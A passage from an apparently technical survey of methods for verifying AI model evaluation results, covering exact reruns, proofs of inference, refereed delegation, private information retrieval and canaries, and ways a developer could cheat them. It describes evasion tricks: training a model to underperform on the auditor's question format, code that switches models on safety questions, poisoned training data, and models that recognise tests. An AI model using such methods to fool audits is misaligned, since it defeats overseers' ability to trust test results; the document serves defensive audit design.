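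Using the same hardware and software on both sides made the temperature change detectable on the Qwen model too. A score that gave more weight to rare, large gaps helped detect the two changes that the simple average missed. The parties should therefore agree on one type of GPU and one serving program, and let the trusted party use the same ones.

A false-alarm rate of 1% is too high if the auditor judges each reply separately, because the probability of at least one false alarm in 72 replies would be about 52%. The auditor can instead pool the replies into one test, or treat a mismatch as a reason to look more closely.

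A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations, as TOPLOC does. It detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than earlier methods of this kind. Like TOPLOC, it cannot show that the developer chose the tokens correctly.

### Exact reruns

Any tolerance gives the developer some freedom. If honest machines disagree on 1% of tokens, a 2,000-token reply has about 20 places where either of two tokens would look normal. The developer could switch to the other token at one of these places, let the model continue, and repeat this at other places until the reply ends in a wrong answer. A single switch would be hard to distinguish from a rounding difference. The DiFR experiments covered wrong settings and simulated bugs, which leave many more traces than this kind of search.

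The alternative is to make the rerun exact. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that ordinary serving software already gives the same result when it runs the same batch on the same setup. Someone who knows the batch and the setup can therefore reproduce a run down to the last bit, without slowing down the original. This fails if the software uses *atomic* operations, in which parallel processes add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya also reproduced runs from several types of Nvidia GPU in software, so the trusted party doesn't need to own the same chip.

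If the developer secretly added a request to a batch or modified the software, an exact rerun could reveal it, because either change could alter the rounding errors in the last digits of the computed values. But the parties have to fix the batches in advance. Otherwise, the developer could try different groupings of the questions until rounding changed a few answers in its favor.

Other tools keep a request's result from depending on what else is in the batch. According to *Vosti* (2026), the widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang offer modes that do this. *LLM-42* (2026) describes software that generates text quickly in the usual way, recomputes each stretch in a fixed way, and releases only the tokens that match. If the developer uses either method for the audit, the auditor can require an exact match.

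### Opening a random path through the calculation

Rather than repeat a whole run, the auditor can check a small part of it. Anchuri and colleagues, in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, have the developer commit to all the activations of a run, its trace, and then open a few of them:

1. The auditor picks a random value in the model's output.
2. The developer opens that value, the values in the previous layer that feed into it, and the weights that connect them.
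3. The auditor recalculates the output value and compares.
4. It picks one of the values from the previous layer at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the prompt.

Checking isolated values would be less effective than checking a complete path. When two models differ, their early layers often behave almost identically, so a random check there would probably miss the difference. A complete path includes the late layers, where the differences are largest, and ends at the prompt, which the auditor already knows.

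On Llama-2-7B, the developer needed 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the trace, and the auditor could check the proof of about 3.4 MB in 12.44 milliseconds. When Anchuri and colleagues ran zkLLM, one of the full proof systems described earlier, on the same machine, it took 388 seconds to produce a proof and 2.36 seconds to check it. zkLLM's proofs are much smaller, at 183 kB.

This method gives a much weaker guarantee than a full proof. Anchuri and colleagues argue that it reliably detects a developer that runs a substantially different model, a property they call *other-model soundness*. Their experiments support this for the models they tried, including the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B. They also tried to forge a trace for the chat version, and none of about 3.5 million paths came close to passing.

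A developer can falsify a test score by running the right model and changing very little. If it alters one value in a layer of *N* values, a random path finds the change with probability at most 1/*N*. For a layer with 4,096 values, by the sampling formula, 95% detection takes about 12,000 paths. At 3.4 MB each, the proofs would total about 40 GB per reply. The auditor could start every path at the score of the reported letter, but the developer could then make its change one layer earlier. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary cheating on language models as an open problem.

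The method also reveals raw activations and weights to the auditor, and it requires a live exchange because it does not yet have a secure non-interactive version.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also has the developer commit to a full trace, but uses cryptographic proofs for randomly selected parts. It distinguishes between sampling requests and sampling within a request. An auditor who does both has to multiply the probabilities, so picking one request in ten and checking a tenth of each gives a 1% chance of finding a single false step.

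### Two parties and a referee

*Refereed delegation* covers every run without proving each one. Two parties each carry out the whole test and commit to their results. The auditor accepts the score if they agree. Otherwise, a referee with little computing power finds out which party is wrong.

Both parties start from the same weights and prompt, so there must be a first step where their calculations differ. *opML* (2024) finds it by repeated halving. The parties compare their intermediate results at the midpoint. If these match, the first difference is in the second half; if not, it is in the first. A calculation with a million steps takes about 20 rounds. The referee then carries out only the disputed step. Both parties agree on its inputs, so at least one of their results must be wrong.

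*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts this to large neural networks. The referee finds the training or inference step where the parties' results diverge, then the first operation in that step where they differ, such as a matrix multiplication. Repeating that operation takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model.

One honest party is enough to expose a false result, however many others take part, because it can always show where a different result went wrong. In the example, an honest second party would expose even a single changed answer, which a small random sample would probably miss. But if all the parties agree to report the same false answers, there is no dispute and the auditor accepts them.

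The method also needs exact reproducibility, or two honest parties could dispute the result. *EigenAI* (2026) makes the same point about a system that settles disputes by rerunning the work. Unless reruns produce identical bits, a simple comparison can't show who is right. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that fixes the order of additions on every GPU. It slowed large matrix multiplications by less than 30% and a Llama model with about a billion parameters by around 60%.

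Refereed delegation takes at least twice as much computation as an ordinary run because two parties do the same work. Arun and colleagues put the total at less than ten times an ordinary run, compared with at least 10,000 times for the proofs they considered. Newer proof systems have narrowed that gap considerably, with Sable at 41 to 90 times, but refereed delegation still takes less computation and doesn't require an integer model.

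### Who could hold a second copy of the weights

Full reruns and refereed delegation both require a second party to have the model's weights. Karvonen and colleagues say that outsiders cannot use their method on a model whose weights are secret. A rival AI company would have the right machines and skills, but it is the party a developer would least trust with its weights. A developer would more readily accept a contractor that depends on it for business, but everyone else would find that contractor's results less convincing.

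A government testing institute may be a better choice to do the reruns if it can protect the weights from theft. This could work for a domestic audit, but a foreign government would have little reason to trust the result. A cloud company with no stake in the audit could also do the reruns, preferably inside a TEE so that its own staff couldn't copy the model. The developer could then run the full test on its usual machines, and only the sample would have to run in the TEE.

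*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes "trusted clusters" for agreements between states. These are small groups of AI chips that both sides can physically secure, so that neither could remove the weights or tamper with the machines unnoticed. Such clusters could also serve a company and its auditor. The paper lists building them as future work, along with finding ways to detect code and data that a cheater has designed to pass a partial rerun.

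The developer can also keep the only copy of the weights, rerun the sampled work itself, and prove the result to the auditor. In *IMMACULATE*, the provider commits to the model's raw scores for each reply before it learns whether the auditor will check that reply. For each reply the auditor checks, the provider reruns the committed reference model inside a cryptographic proof and reveals only how far the two sets of scores differ. The weights stay secret, and the provider has to produce proofs only for the sampled replies.

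## Hiding the audit questions from the developer

An auditor with API access can send its 1,000 questions to the model and score the replies itself. This stops the developer from miscounting the answers or leaving out a bad run, but the developer still sees every question. If it can tell that the questions come from an auditor, it can handle them differently. In the running example, changing 41 right answers to wrong ones is enough to pass. The auditor could keep the developer from knowing which questions count or, more ambitiously, from reading the questions at all.

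### Special answers for the auditor

Companies usually know when they are being audited, because regulators announce the audit or the company can easily spot it. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) describes a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public ad library for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads it found. The regulators then found fewer scam ads, although Meta had not started to filter scams systematically.

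*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists other known tricks, such as presenting a biased sample of decisions or giving fair-looking explanations for unfair ones. (Some language models also recognise tests without any help from the developer, which is a separate problem.)

An auditor could pose as an ordinary customer, but an unreleased model has no customers, and 1,000 questions about pathogens would stand out anyway.

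A company can defeat a query-only audit without giving a false answer. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies a company that answers honestly during the audit and then switches to another model. The new model gives the same answers to the audited queries, in case the auditor asks them again, but can behave differently on all other queries.

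Their audits measure the *demographic parity gap*, the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a favourable decision. If a bank's model approves 30% of men and 20% of women, the gap is 0.10. The gap would be negative if women did better, so it can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of 2. Suppose the auditor has queried 10% of each group, and the company uses a type of model flexible enough to fit any set of answers. The auditor then learns nothing from the answers about the other 90%, and the new model's gap can still lie anywhere in a range of 1.8. No strategy for choosing the queries does better than picking them at random.

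A company can make a flexible model hard to audit with little loss of accuracy. For each of four common types of model, the researchers compared the most accurate version with the version that was hardest to audit, using data about students, re-arrests and incomes. In ten of the twelve combinations of model type and dataset, the loss of accuracy was below 1%. On the two larger datasets, the most accurate versions were easy to audit, so a company would have to choose a hard-to-audit version deliberately. These were small models for tables of data, but large language models are far more flexible.

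### More queries or more access

Asking more questions does little to expose special answers either. In Goyal and colleagues' simulation of swapped responses, described earlier, the developer substituted a similar input for which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

The researchers scored their detectors by how often a detector rated a random swapped response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.50. Detectors that saw only the model's yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.50, even with 1,400 queries for each of roughly 1,050 training models. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, and access to the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, plausibly because it retains more information about which input the model actually processed.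 At every level of access, using more than about 100 queries per model helped little.

These gains bring the average to just under 0.70, which is far from reliable. A careless cheat is easier to catch. When the simulated developer took the nearest input with the opposite answer, the raw scores were suspiciously close to zero, and the detectors were almost perfect without access to any hidden layers.

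When the developer was honest and the auditor only wanted to estimate a fairness gap, however, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 with all but the smallest estimators, while access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. An auditor negotiating for access should therefore first decide whether it is worried about measurement error or cheating.

### Canaries

A *canary* is a test question for which the auditor already knows the answer the model really gives. The developer must not be able to recognise it. In a fairness audit, the auditor can ask the company's public service the question beforehand. If the answer changes during the audit, the company is treating the auditor differently from other users. In the running example, the model is unreleased, so a trusted party could run a few of the questions in advance.

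Suppose the developer changes *m* of *n* answers and the auditor has *k* canaries. Let *q* be the probability that a canary is indistinguishable from the other questions. The probability of catching the developer is

1 − (1 − *q* × *m*/*n*)^*k*.

This is the formula for random reruns with the extra factor *q*. The chance of detection is low when the developer can pass by changing only a few decisions. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues consider an audit of 400 people, 200 from each group, in which the gap between the groups' rates is 0.01 above the permitted tolerance. Changing one decision moves a group's rate by 1/200, or 0.005, so two changes remove the excess. Five canaries with *q* = 0.8 would catch this only 2% of the time.

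### Private information retrieval

More canaries would help, but each one takes effort to prepare. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues instead propose R2esPIR, a protocol meant to force the developer to change more answers. It uses *private information retrieval*, a way to fetch one item from someone's database without revealing which item.

Suppose the developer holds four answers, C, A, D and B, stored as 3, 1, 4 and 2, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor encrypts the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 0 and sends them to the developer. The encryption is *homomorphic*, which means the developer can calculate with the encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The developer multiplies each one by the corresponding answer and adds the results. The total is an encrypted 4, which only the auditor can decrypt. Because the encryption uses fresh randomness each time, the developer can't tell the 1 from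 the zeros.

The developer has to include every item in the sum, because it could skip one only if it knew the auditor didn't want it. A scheme called SimplePIR reduces the resulting delay by arranging the items in a grid and doing most of the calculation before the first query. An extension, VeriSimplePIR, adds a commitment to the whole database.

The commitment is necessary because a malicious server could otherwise return false or outdated data without the client noticing, as *Can Verifiable PIR Match the Online Efficiency of SimplePIR?* (2026) points out. With VeriSimplePIR, the auditor can check that every answer comes from the database the developer committed to.

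Checking answers can reveal to the developer which questions are in the audit. A developer could corrupt its answer to question 417 and watch the auditor's reaction. If the auditor complained, the developer would know that 417 was in the audit. *Publicly Verifiable Private Information Retrieval Protocols Based on Function Secret Sharing* (2025) describes this as a selective-failure attack and proposes a scheme that resists it. The scheme also lets third parties check answers without learning the query. A simpler precaution is for the auditor to finish all its retrievals before reacting to any of them.

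### The R2esPIR protocol

Applied to the running example, with its pool of 5,000 questions, the protocol has four steps:

1. *The parties agree on the candidate set,* here all 5,000 questions. Either side can propose additions or deletions.
2. *The developer runs the model on every candidate* and commits to the table of answers.
3. *The auditor secretly picks 1,000 questions at random,* including some canaries, and retrieves those answers.
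4. *The auditor calculates the score.*

The retrieval takes little time. In the paper's measurements, fetching one item from a 128 KiB table took 1.1 milliseconds and 8 KiB of data. A 1 GiB table took 117 milliseconds and 855 KiB, and an 8 GiB table took 3.6 seconds and 2.4 MiB. The paper gives no times for the preparation beforehand. The 5,000 letters in the example would fit in about 1.3 kB, so 1,000 retrievals should take about a second and 8 MB. The developer's main extra work is running the model on five times as many questions.

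According to the paper, the auditor also learns nothing about the answers it doesn't retrieve. Ordinary private information retrieval does not guarantee this, because it protects only the party making the query. In SimplePIR, each reply covers a whole column of the grid, so an auditor could learn more answers than it requested. A developer that objects to this would need a variant that protects both sides.

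### How many answers the developer must change

The paper's main theorem gives a number of changes with which the developer would pass a hidden audit with a chosen probability:

(excess gap + margin) × (size of the smaller group among the candidates).

The margin allows for an unlucky draw. It equals √(2 ln(4/*δ*)/*n*), where *δ* is the risk of failing that the developer accepts and *n* is the size of the smaller group in the audit.

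In the next version of the 400-person audit, the people are drawn secretly from 2,000 candidates, 1,000 in each group. If the developer wants a 95% chance of passing, *δ* is 0.05 and the margin is 0.209, so it changes (0.01 + 0.209) × 1,000, or about 220 answers. Five canaries would catch it about 37% of the time, compared with 2% when it knew the audit set.

The theorem proves that 220 changes are enough, but fewer may also be enough. A sharper formula in the paper's appendix lowers the figure to 198. The paper nonetheless presents 220 as the number of changes that R2esPIR forces on the developer.

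A developer willing to risk failing the audit can change far fewer answers. Ten changes bring the gap among the 2,000 candidates down to the tolerance, and the gap in a random audit set is then within the tolerance about half the time. Ten changes in 2,000 are the same proportion as two in 400, so the canaries still catch the developer only 2% of the time. Enlarging the candidate set improves detection only if the developer makes extra changes as a safety margin, because otherwise the number of changes grows in proportion to the number of answers that could contain one.

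The theorem overstates that margin. If about half of each group gets a favourable decision, the normal approximation suggests that 84 changes give a 95% chance of passing. Five canaries would detect those changes about 16% of the time, which is eight times better than 2% but less than half the 37% that the theorem suggests.

The formula also requires a tolerance of at least 0.209, since the developer would have to get the gap 0.209 below the tolerance and the gap can't be negative. A lender could then approve 50% of one group and 30% of the other and still comply. With a stricter tolerance of 0.05, even a company with no gap would fail about a quarter of the time, because 400 people are too few to measure the gap precisely.

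In the running example, the developer has to change 41 answers to pass if it knows the 1,000 questions. If the auditor secretly draws the 1,000 questions from a pool of 5,000, the developer has to change about 320 answers for a 95% chance of passing. This raises the share of altered answers from 4.1% to 6.4%, so ten canaries with *q* = 0.8 would catch the developer 41% of the time instead of 28%.

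### Results on three datasets

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues applied their formulas to models trained on credit-card defaults, re-arrests (the COMPAS data) and hate speech on Twitter (HateDay). They set the tolerance at half the model's true gap and let the auditor retrieve half the candidates. The table shows one group comparison per dataset, with 50 canaries.

| | Credit cards, by gender | COMPAS, by race | HateDay, by language |
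|---|---|---|---|
| True gap | 0.028 | 0.164 | 0.008 |
| Candidates | 13,500 | 2,778 | 36,450 |
| Changes if the developer knows the audit set | 38 | 39 | 7 |
| Changes if the audit set is hidden | 152 | 156 | 26 |
| Detection if the developer knows the audit set | 20.2% | 67.9% | 1.5% |
| Detection if the audit set is hidden | 36.4% | 90.0% | 2.8% |

Detection improved by up to a factor of two across all seven comparisons in the paper when the audit questions were hidden, but largely because of how the researchers defined the two cases. The paper acknowledges that the theorem's target was out of reach in some comparisons because the tolerance was smaller than the margin. By its own formula, this was true of all seven. The researchers therefore counted the changes needed to remove the whole gap when the audit set was hidden, but only those needed to remove half of it when the set was known.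 Removing the whole gap means altering twice the share of answers, which roughly doubles the chance of detection when that chance is small.

A developer that stopped at the tolerance would face the same risk of detection as in an open audit and would pass about half the time. With the questions hidden, it could no longer be sure of passing, which might deter a covert developer that faces a heavy penalty for failing.

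The HateDay figures show that canaries help little when one group is small. The smaller group makes up only 8% of the candidates, so a few changes shift its rate. The researchers recommend large, representative candidate sets and audit samples with enough people from each group. They also suggest having the developer label the smallest group first, so that any later changes would have to be in the larger group, where each one has less effect.

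### What secrecy adds to a commitment

A simpler protocol would give much of the same protection without encrypted queries. The developer could commit to all 5,000 answers in a Merkle tree before the parties draw 1,000 of them with a joint random number. It would then open those 1,000. Since it couldn't change any answers after the draw, it would still have to change about 320 beforehand to be 95% sure of passing.

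Private information retrieval is useful if the selection must remain secret after the audit. The auditor can then reuse the same canaries, and the company can't clean up only the cases the auditor examined, as Meta did, or switch to a model that preserves only the audited answers.

Because the questions are hidden, the developer can't check that the auditor picked them at random or added up the score correctly. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* notes that work on manipulated audits generally treats the auditor as trusted. The auditor could commit to its selection beforehand and reveal it to a judge if there is a dispute.

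Neither protocol hides the content of the questions. The developer has to read all 5,000, including the 4,000 that the auditor might have kept for later audits.

### Secure two-party computation

*Secure two-party computation* lets two parties calculate a result from their secret inputs without revealing those inputs to each other. In an audit, the developer would supply the weights and the auditor would supply the questions. A TEE can do the same much faster, but secure two-party computation doesn't require anyone to trust a chip maker.

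Most current systems split each intermediate value into two random-looking *shares*, one for each party. Suppose the auditor has a secret input of 7, the developer has a secret weight of 3, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits.

1. The auditor encrypts the 7 homomorphically and sends it.
2. The developer multiplies it by 3, subtracts a random number, say 58, and returns the encrypted result.
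3. The auditor decrypts 63, because 21 − 58 is −37, which is the same as 63 when only the last two digits count.

The auditor now holds 63 and the developer holds 58. These shares add up to 121, which gives the correct product, 21, but neither party knows the product. To add two shared values, each party adds its own shares of them. Matrix multiplication consists of many such products and sums, so the parties can compute a layer without revealing anything.

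Operations such as softmax are harder. *An Efficient Private GPT Never Autoregressively Decodes* (2025) describes the usual approach, which uses homomorphic encryption for the multiplications and other interactive protocols for the rest. The homomorphic encryption takes a lot of computation but few messages. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to check AI services, notes that some systems replace the difficult functions with simpler approximations. As with cryptographic proofs, the parties might then be testing a slightly different model from the original.

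In the usual setup, which *EncFormer* (2026) follows, both sides know the model's architecture, and the client (here the auditor) learns the output. *SecDTD* (2026) notes that these protocols aren't designed to hide the result, since at least one party needs it. If the developer doesn't want the auditor to see every answer, the parties can include the scoring in the calculation and reveal only the total score.

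Someone also has to check that completely hidden questions are good, a problem *TRUCE* identifies for private benchmarks in general. The developer can read a shared set of candidate questions and object to bad ones, but if the questions are completely hidden, it would have to rely on a reviewer whom both sides trust.

### The cost of passive and malicious security

The survey reports that PUMA, the first system of this kind to run a model with seven billion parameters, took about five minutes per generated token. At that rate, 1,000 one-letter answers would take about three and a half days. If the model reasoned for 2,000 tokens before each answer, the audit would take 19 years on one such installation. PUMA uses three parties and assumes that all of them are passive. A later system, BumbleBee, ran a model of the same size with only two parties. Most published tests stop at models the size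 of BERT, which has at most a few hundred million parameters.

These systems keep the questions secret from a passive developer, but they don't ensure the answers are right. A malicious developer could add a constant to its share of the model's score for the letter C. The model would then choose C more often, and its test score would fall. The developer could do this without reading any questions, and the auditor would see only a normal-looking share. It could also load weaker weights at the start.

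Protocols designed for malicious parties can prevent the first trick by attaching a tag to each shared value. The tag is the value multiplied by a secret key that neither party knows, and the parties hold the tag in shares too. A developer that adds 5 to a value must also add five times the key to the tag, so it would have to guess the key. To prevent the second trick, the developer must also prove that its weights match its earlier commitment.

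No one appears to have measured the overhead of this protection for a large language model. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025), a survey of private inference for the type of model behind modern chatbots, describes passive security as the common assumption and existing systems as less resistant to malicious attacks. Two newer designs, EncFormer and *DegreeSpar* (2026), still assume that both parties follow the protocol. PUMA's five minutes per token is therefore the time for passive security only, and protection against a malicious developer would add to it.

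Measurements exist for private information retrieval. According to Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, VeriSimplePIR's protection against a malicious server adds no overhead to answering queries. *Can Verifiable PIR Match the Online Efficiency of SimplePIR?* describes another verifiable design that needs less client storage than VeriSimplePIR but 2.5 times as much server work. These figures are of little use for estimating the overhead for language models, because a retrieval needs only one matrix multiplication, while a language model performs hundreds for every token, with softmax and other difficult functions in between.

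## What a verified run leaves unchecked

Suppose the developer in the running example proves that its committed weights answered 540 of the 1,000 questions correctly, and the auditor finds no fault in the proof. The score can still be misleading. The developer may have left out other runs, or may give its customers a different system. The agreed code or the training data may contain a trick, and the test may be a poor measure of what the model can do. A developer that expects a bad score can also stop before it has to report one.

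### Omitted runs

A proof covers only the run that the developer presents. Suppose the protocol calls for the average of five runs, and the scores are 612, 590, 605, 588 and 615. The average is 602, above the limit of 600, so the model fails. If the developer claims that the fifth run never took place and presents valid proofs of the other four, the average is 598.75 and the model passes.

To prevent this, the parties number the runs in advance and record them in an append-only public log, like the one that holds the timestamped commitments.

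1. Before each run, the developer posts its number, the hashes of the model, questions and settings, and the hash of the previous entry.
2. After the run, it posts a commitment to the answers.
3. At an agreed deadline, the auditor checks that every number from 1 to 5 has both entries.
4. A run without a result counts as a failure. In this test, that means 1,000 correct answers.

Leaving out the fifth run would now raise the average to 679. If a machine crashes, the developer can restart the run with the same number and seed. On reproducible machines the restarted run will produce the same result, so the developer can't use a restart to get a better one.

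Reporting standards also cover some of this information. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state the number of runs and the outcome of any major variations. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, also includes a timeline of runs and any unreported tests of earlier versions. But a developer that hides a run can also omit it from these reports.

The log has a similar weakness, because it shows only the runs that the developer has entered. *MemStrata* (2026), a benchmark paper, acknowledges that its own checks have this limit. They account for every test item, which reveals accidental omissions, but a malicious reporter could still select favourable results outside the test software.

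Baker and colleagues propose that each AI chip issue a signed certificate for every job and securely store a count of the certificates issued. If a chip reports seven certificates and the developer hands over five, two jobs are missing. As with attestations, a fresh random number in each request prevents replays. Alternatively, chips could lose some of their functions unless they regularly submit their certificates and get a receipt.

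Baker and colleagues also suggest comparing the computing time of all declared jobs with the total available. This comparison is meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months, and it would miss a short test. A company with 100,000 GPUs has 2.4 million GPU-hours a day, and an extra run of 1,000 short questions might take less than one GPU-hour.

It is easier to make secret runs useless by drawing the questions and the seed only after the developer commits to its model, but the developer can still choose a favourable checkpoint before committing.

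### Refusing to finish

The developer usually learns the score before the auditor does. If it doesn't like a score of 640, it can stop sending messages and blame a power cut. Cryptography can't force the developer to send the remaining messages, though it can expose a false one.

In 1986 the cryptographer Richard Cleve proved that no exchange of messages fully solves this problem for two sides that want to toss a fair coin. With the commitment method described earlier, the side that opens its commitment last sees the result first. If it wants heads and sees tails, it can quit. The other side still needs a result, so it tosses its own coin. A side that quits whenever it sees tails therefore gets heads 75% of the time instead of 50%.

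Spreading the toss over many messages reduces this advantage but never removes it. At each point, each side has a fallback, which is the result it would announce if the other quit then. The two fallbacks are unrelated at the start and agree by the end. At some point in between, one side's fallback must predict the final result better than the other's.

Cleve's attacker exploits that lead. *From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (2021) describes how the attacker follows the rules up to a chosen round, then uses its own fallback to decide when to quit. According to *On the Complexity of Fair Coin Flipping* (2021), some attack of this kind always shifts the other side's result by an amount proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is the number of rounds. A later protocol reaches this limit. Reducing the bias to about one in a million would therefore take on the order of a million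 rounds.

Cleve's proof assumes that if one side quits, the other must still announce a result. *An Almost-Optimally Fair Three-Party Coin-Flipping Protocol* (2021) describes a weaker standard, *security with abort*, under which the remaining side may announce nothing. The paper also notes that two parties can compute many other functions with complete fairness. But those protocols need both parties to take part, and an auditor without the weights can't calculate the score alone.

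An audit can use the weaker standard because the auditor can see that the developer has quit. A contract or law then has to determine what happens next, including a deadline after which silence counts as a failed audit. It can allow a few days for real outages, provided that the developer resumes with the same committed inputs and seed.

Second, refusing an audit must hurt the developer at least as much as failing it. Suppose a failed test delays a launch and costs the developer $10 million, while withdrawing from the audit costs $2 million in bad publicity. A developer that sees a failing score will withdraw, and the public will see almost only passes. Baker and colleagues point out that the rules can make refusal a violation in itself, or establish a presumption that the refusing party has something to hide, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

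A developer can also predict its score from practice tests and decline to sign the contract. No deadline in the contract can prevent that. Preventing it requires a legal duty to be audited, or customers who won't buy an unaudited model.

### Matching the tested and deployed systems

South and colleagues describe a "Volkswagen scenario", named after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleaner during emissions tests. In their scenario, a company fine-tunes a model for safety, which loses some performance as a result. The company reports the fine-tuned model's safety results and then serves customers the original model.

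An auditor could look for such a switch by comparing the deployed service's replies with those of the tested model. This comparison is unreliable because models from the same family can behave very similarly. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) adds that a company can hide the remaining differences with a prompt or by editing the replies. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a company that substitutes another model on only a fraction of requests, which makes the switch even harder to detect.

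South and colleagues propose a challenge that doesn't depend on judging style:

1. The company answers a customer in the ordinary way and stores the input, the output and the hash of the weights. This takes almost no extra computation.
2. The customer or an auditor later picks a reply and challenges the company to prove where it came from.
3. The company makes a proof of correct execution for that reply. The hash of the weights must match the one in the audit.
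4. If the company can't produce a matching proof, it fails the challenge.

The company doesn't know which replies people will challenge, so it has a reason to use the audited model every time. As with random reruns, 299 challenges give a 95% chance of exposing a company that uses another model for 1% of replies. At Sable's price of 6.4 cents per proof for a model with public weights, the 299 proofs would cost about $19. The company would also have to serve the integer version and record its random choices.

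South and colleagues suggest that the company could pay for such checks where the law requires them. Otherwise, a customer could pay the cost of a proof, *c*, and receive a reward of *c*/*p* if the company fails, where *p* is the chance that a challenge exposes a substitution. The customer would then break even on average. If *p* is 1% and a proof costs 6.4 cents, the reward would be $6.40. A customer of an honest company would never receive the reward, so somebody else may have to fund routine checks.

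The proof shows that the audited model can produce the reply, which is slightly weaker than showing that it did. If the company ran a substitute model that happened to give the same one-letter answer, it would still pass the challenge. Long replies are better to challenge because two models rarely produce the same long text.

The alternative is *attested inference*. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests running the same code and weights in a TEE during the evaluation and in deployment. Before sending a message, the customer's software checks the attestation and compares the hashes with those in the audit report. This covers every request instead of a sample, but the customer has to trust the hardware, as an auditor does when the test runs in a TEE.

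*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a mixture of the two. For each request, the company records hashed activations at the boundaries between groups of layers. The client picks a group, and a TEE reruns it and compares the result with the record. The company can therefore serve its model on ordinary machines and use the TEE only for checks.

### What happens after an update

A deployed system includes more than weights, and the two methods respond differently when a part of it changes.

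| Change | Challenge to prove a reply | Attested inference |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | The proof no longer matches the audited hash | The hash changes, and customers' software rejects the service until the auditor approves it |
| New system prompt | Goes unnoticed unless the proof also covers a commitment to the prompt | Visible if the attestation covers the prompt |
| New filter or tool | Outside the proof | Visible if it runs inside the TEE, but not if it runs on another server |
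| Faster software for the same integer model | Nothing changes, because the replies are the same | The hash changes although the model has not |

With the challenge, the developer also has to keep its old weights for as long as people may ask about old replies. With attestation, even a harmless repair needs the auditor's approval.

Honest companies change their systems often. According to *API-TAIL*, they choose default prompts, sampling settings and serving software, usually without documenting them. *CertClaim* (2026), a proposal for checking the model behind a coding service, finds that existing tests either flag honest providers after an authorised change or miss modified versions of the claimed model. Allowing larger differences in these tests doesn't fix both errors. *CertClaim* instead includes the authorised versions in the claim and tests whether one of them explains all the evidence.

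An auditor could apply the same idea to a certificate that permits, say, two number formats and three system prompts. The auditor would have to test each of the six combinations, or explain why a result for one also holds for another.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it is valid and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review, and automated monitoring would check for smaller changes between reviews.

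Repeating the audit takes little computing when the test is short, but the supply of unseen questions is limited. The auditor's pool of 5,000 questions is enough for five audits, so a company that changed its weights every week would use it up in five weeks.

Customers can't challenge or inspect a model that the company uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues stress that such a model can also cause harm, so the auditor needs access to the company itself to check what it runs internally.

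### Hostile code and data

A developer can also hide a trick in the agreed program. Baker and colleagues give the example of code that swaps in a safer model whenever it receives a safety-related question. In the running example, the committed program could send questions containing words such as "toxin" to a second, weaker model whose weights are in the same committed file. The proof, the attestation and a rerun would all confirm the score of 540, because the program ran as written.

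If customers got the same program, a switch triggered by the topic would give them some protection, although a thief could still extract the stronger model. A switch triggered by the test's format, such as four lettered answer choices, would not protect anyone.

The simplest defence is for the auditor to supply a standard program for running the model, so that the developer contributes only the weights and settings. When the audit also covers training, the developer has to submit more of its own code. Baker and colleagues describe a training program that ignores the training calculation and overwrites the weights with finished ones, which the developer has encoded in the "data". They suggest requiring the code to have the structure of ordinary training:

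*W*ᵢ₊₁ = *W*ᵢ + *u*(*g*₁, …, *g*ᵢ), where *g*ᵢ = ∇*L*(*f*(*X*ᵢ; *W*ᵢ)).

Here *W*ᵢ is the set of weights at step *i*, *X*ᵢ is a batch of training data, and *f* is the model. The loss *L* measures how wrong the model's outputs are. The gradient *g*ᵢ gives the direction of weight change that alters the loss fastest, and the update rule *u* uses the gradients up to step *i* to compute a change in the weights.

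The auditor connects these parts with its own code and runs each one in a sandbox. It can replace the developer's gradient calculation with one it knows to be correct and limit the length of the update rule, for instance to 10,000 characters. The developer then couldn't simply copy finished weights into place. The auditor can concentrate on the model's forward calculation, where the developer has most of its remaining freedom. Code in this form may run slowly, so the developer may also have to submit a fast version, and the auditor checks that the two give similar results.

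The auditor can also have an AI model read the code, or use formal verification to prove that the code behaves as required. Formal verification is difficult and may tightly restrict how engineers write the program. The auditor only has to show that no dormant trick affected many of the inputs in this audit, not find every such trick, and it can look for signs of these effects in a sample of the inputs.

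Malicious data is harder to find because the code can be entirely normal. A developer could train its model to answer badly whenever it sees the auditor's question format, and the trick would then be part of the weights. Baker and colleagues list several checks on training data:

- compare its word statistics with those of ordinary text;
- trace a random sample of it to its sources;
- measure how well a trusted model predicts it;
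- have a capable AI model search it for anything suspicious.

Each check has gaps. Someone could, for example, plant a hidden message in a public dataset or design a program to generate malicious synthetic data. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that these defences are heuristic, that experimental tests are limited, and that new attacks may appear. They suggest storing the material securely so that auditors can re-examine it with better methods. The chance of being discovered later might deter a developer from acting covertly.

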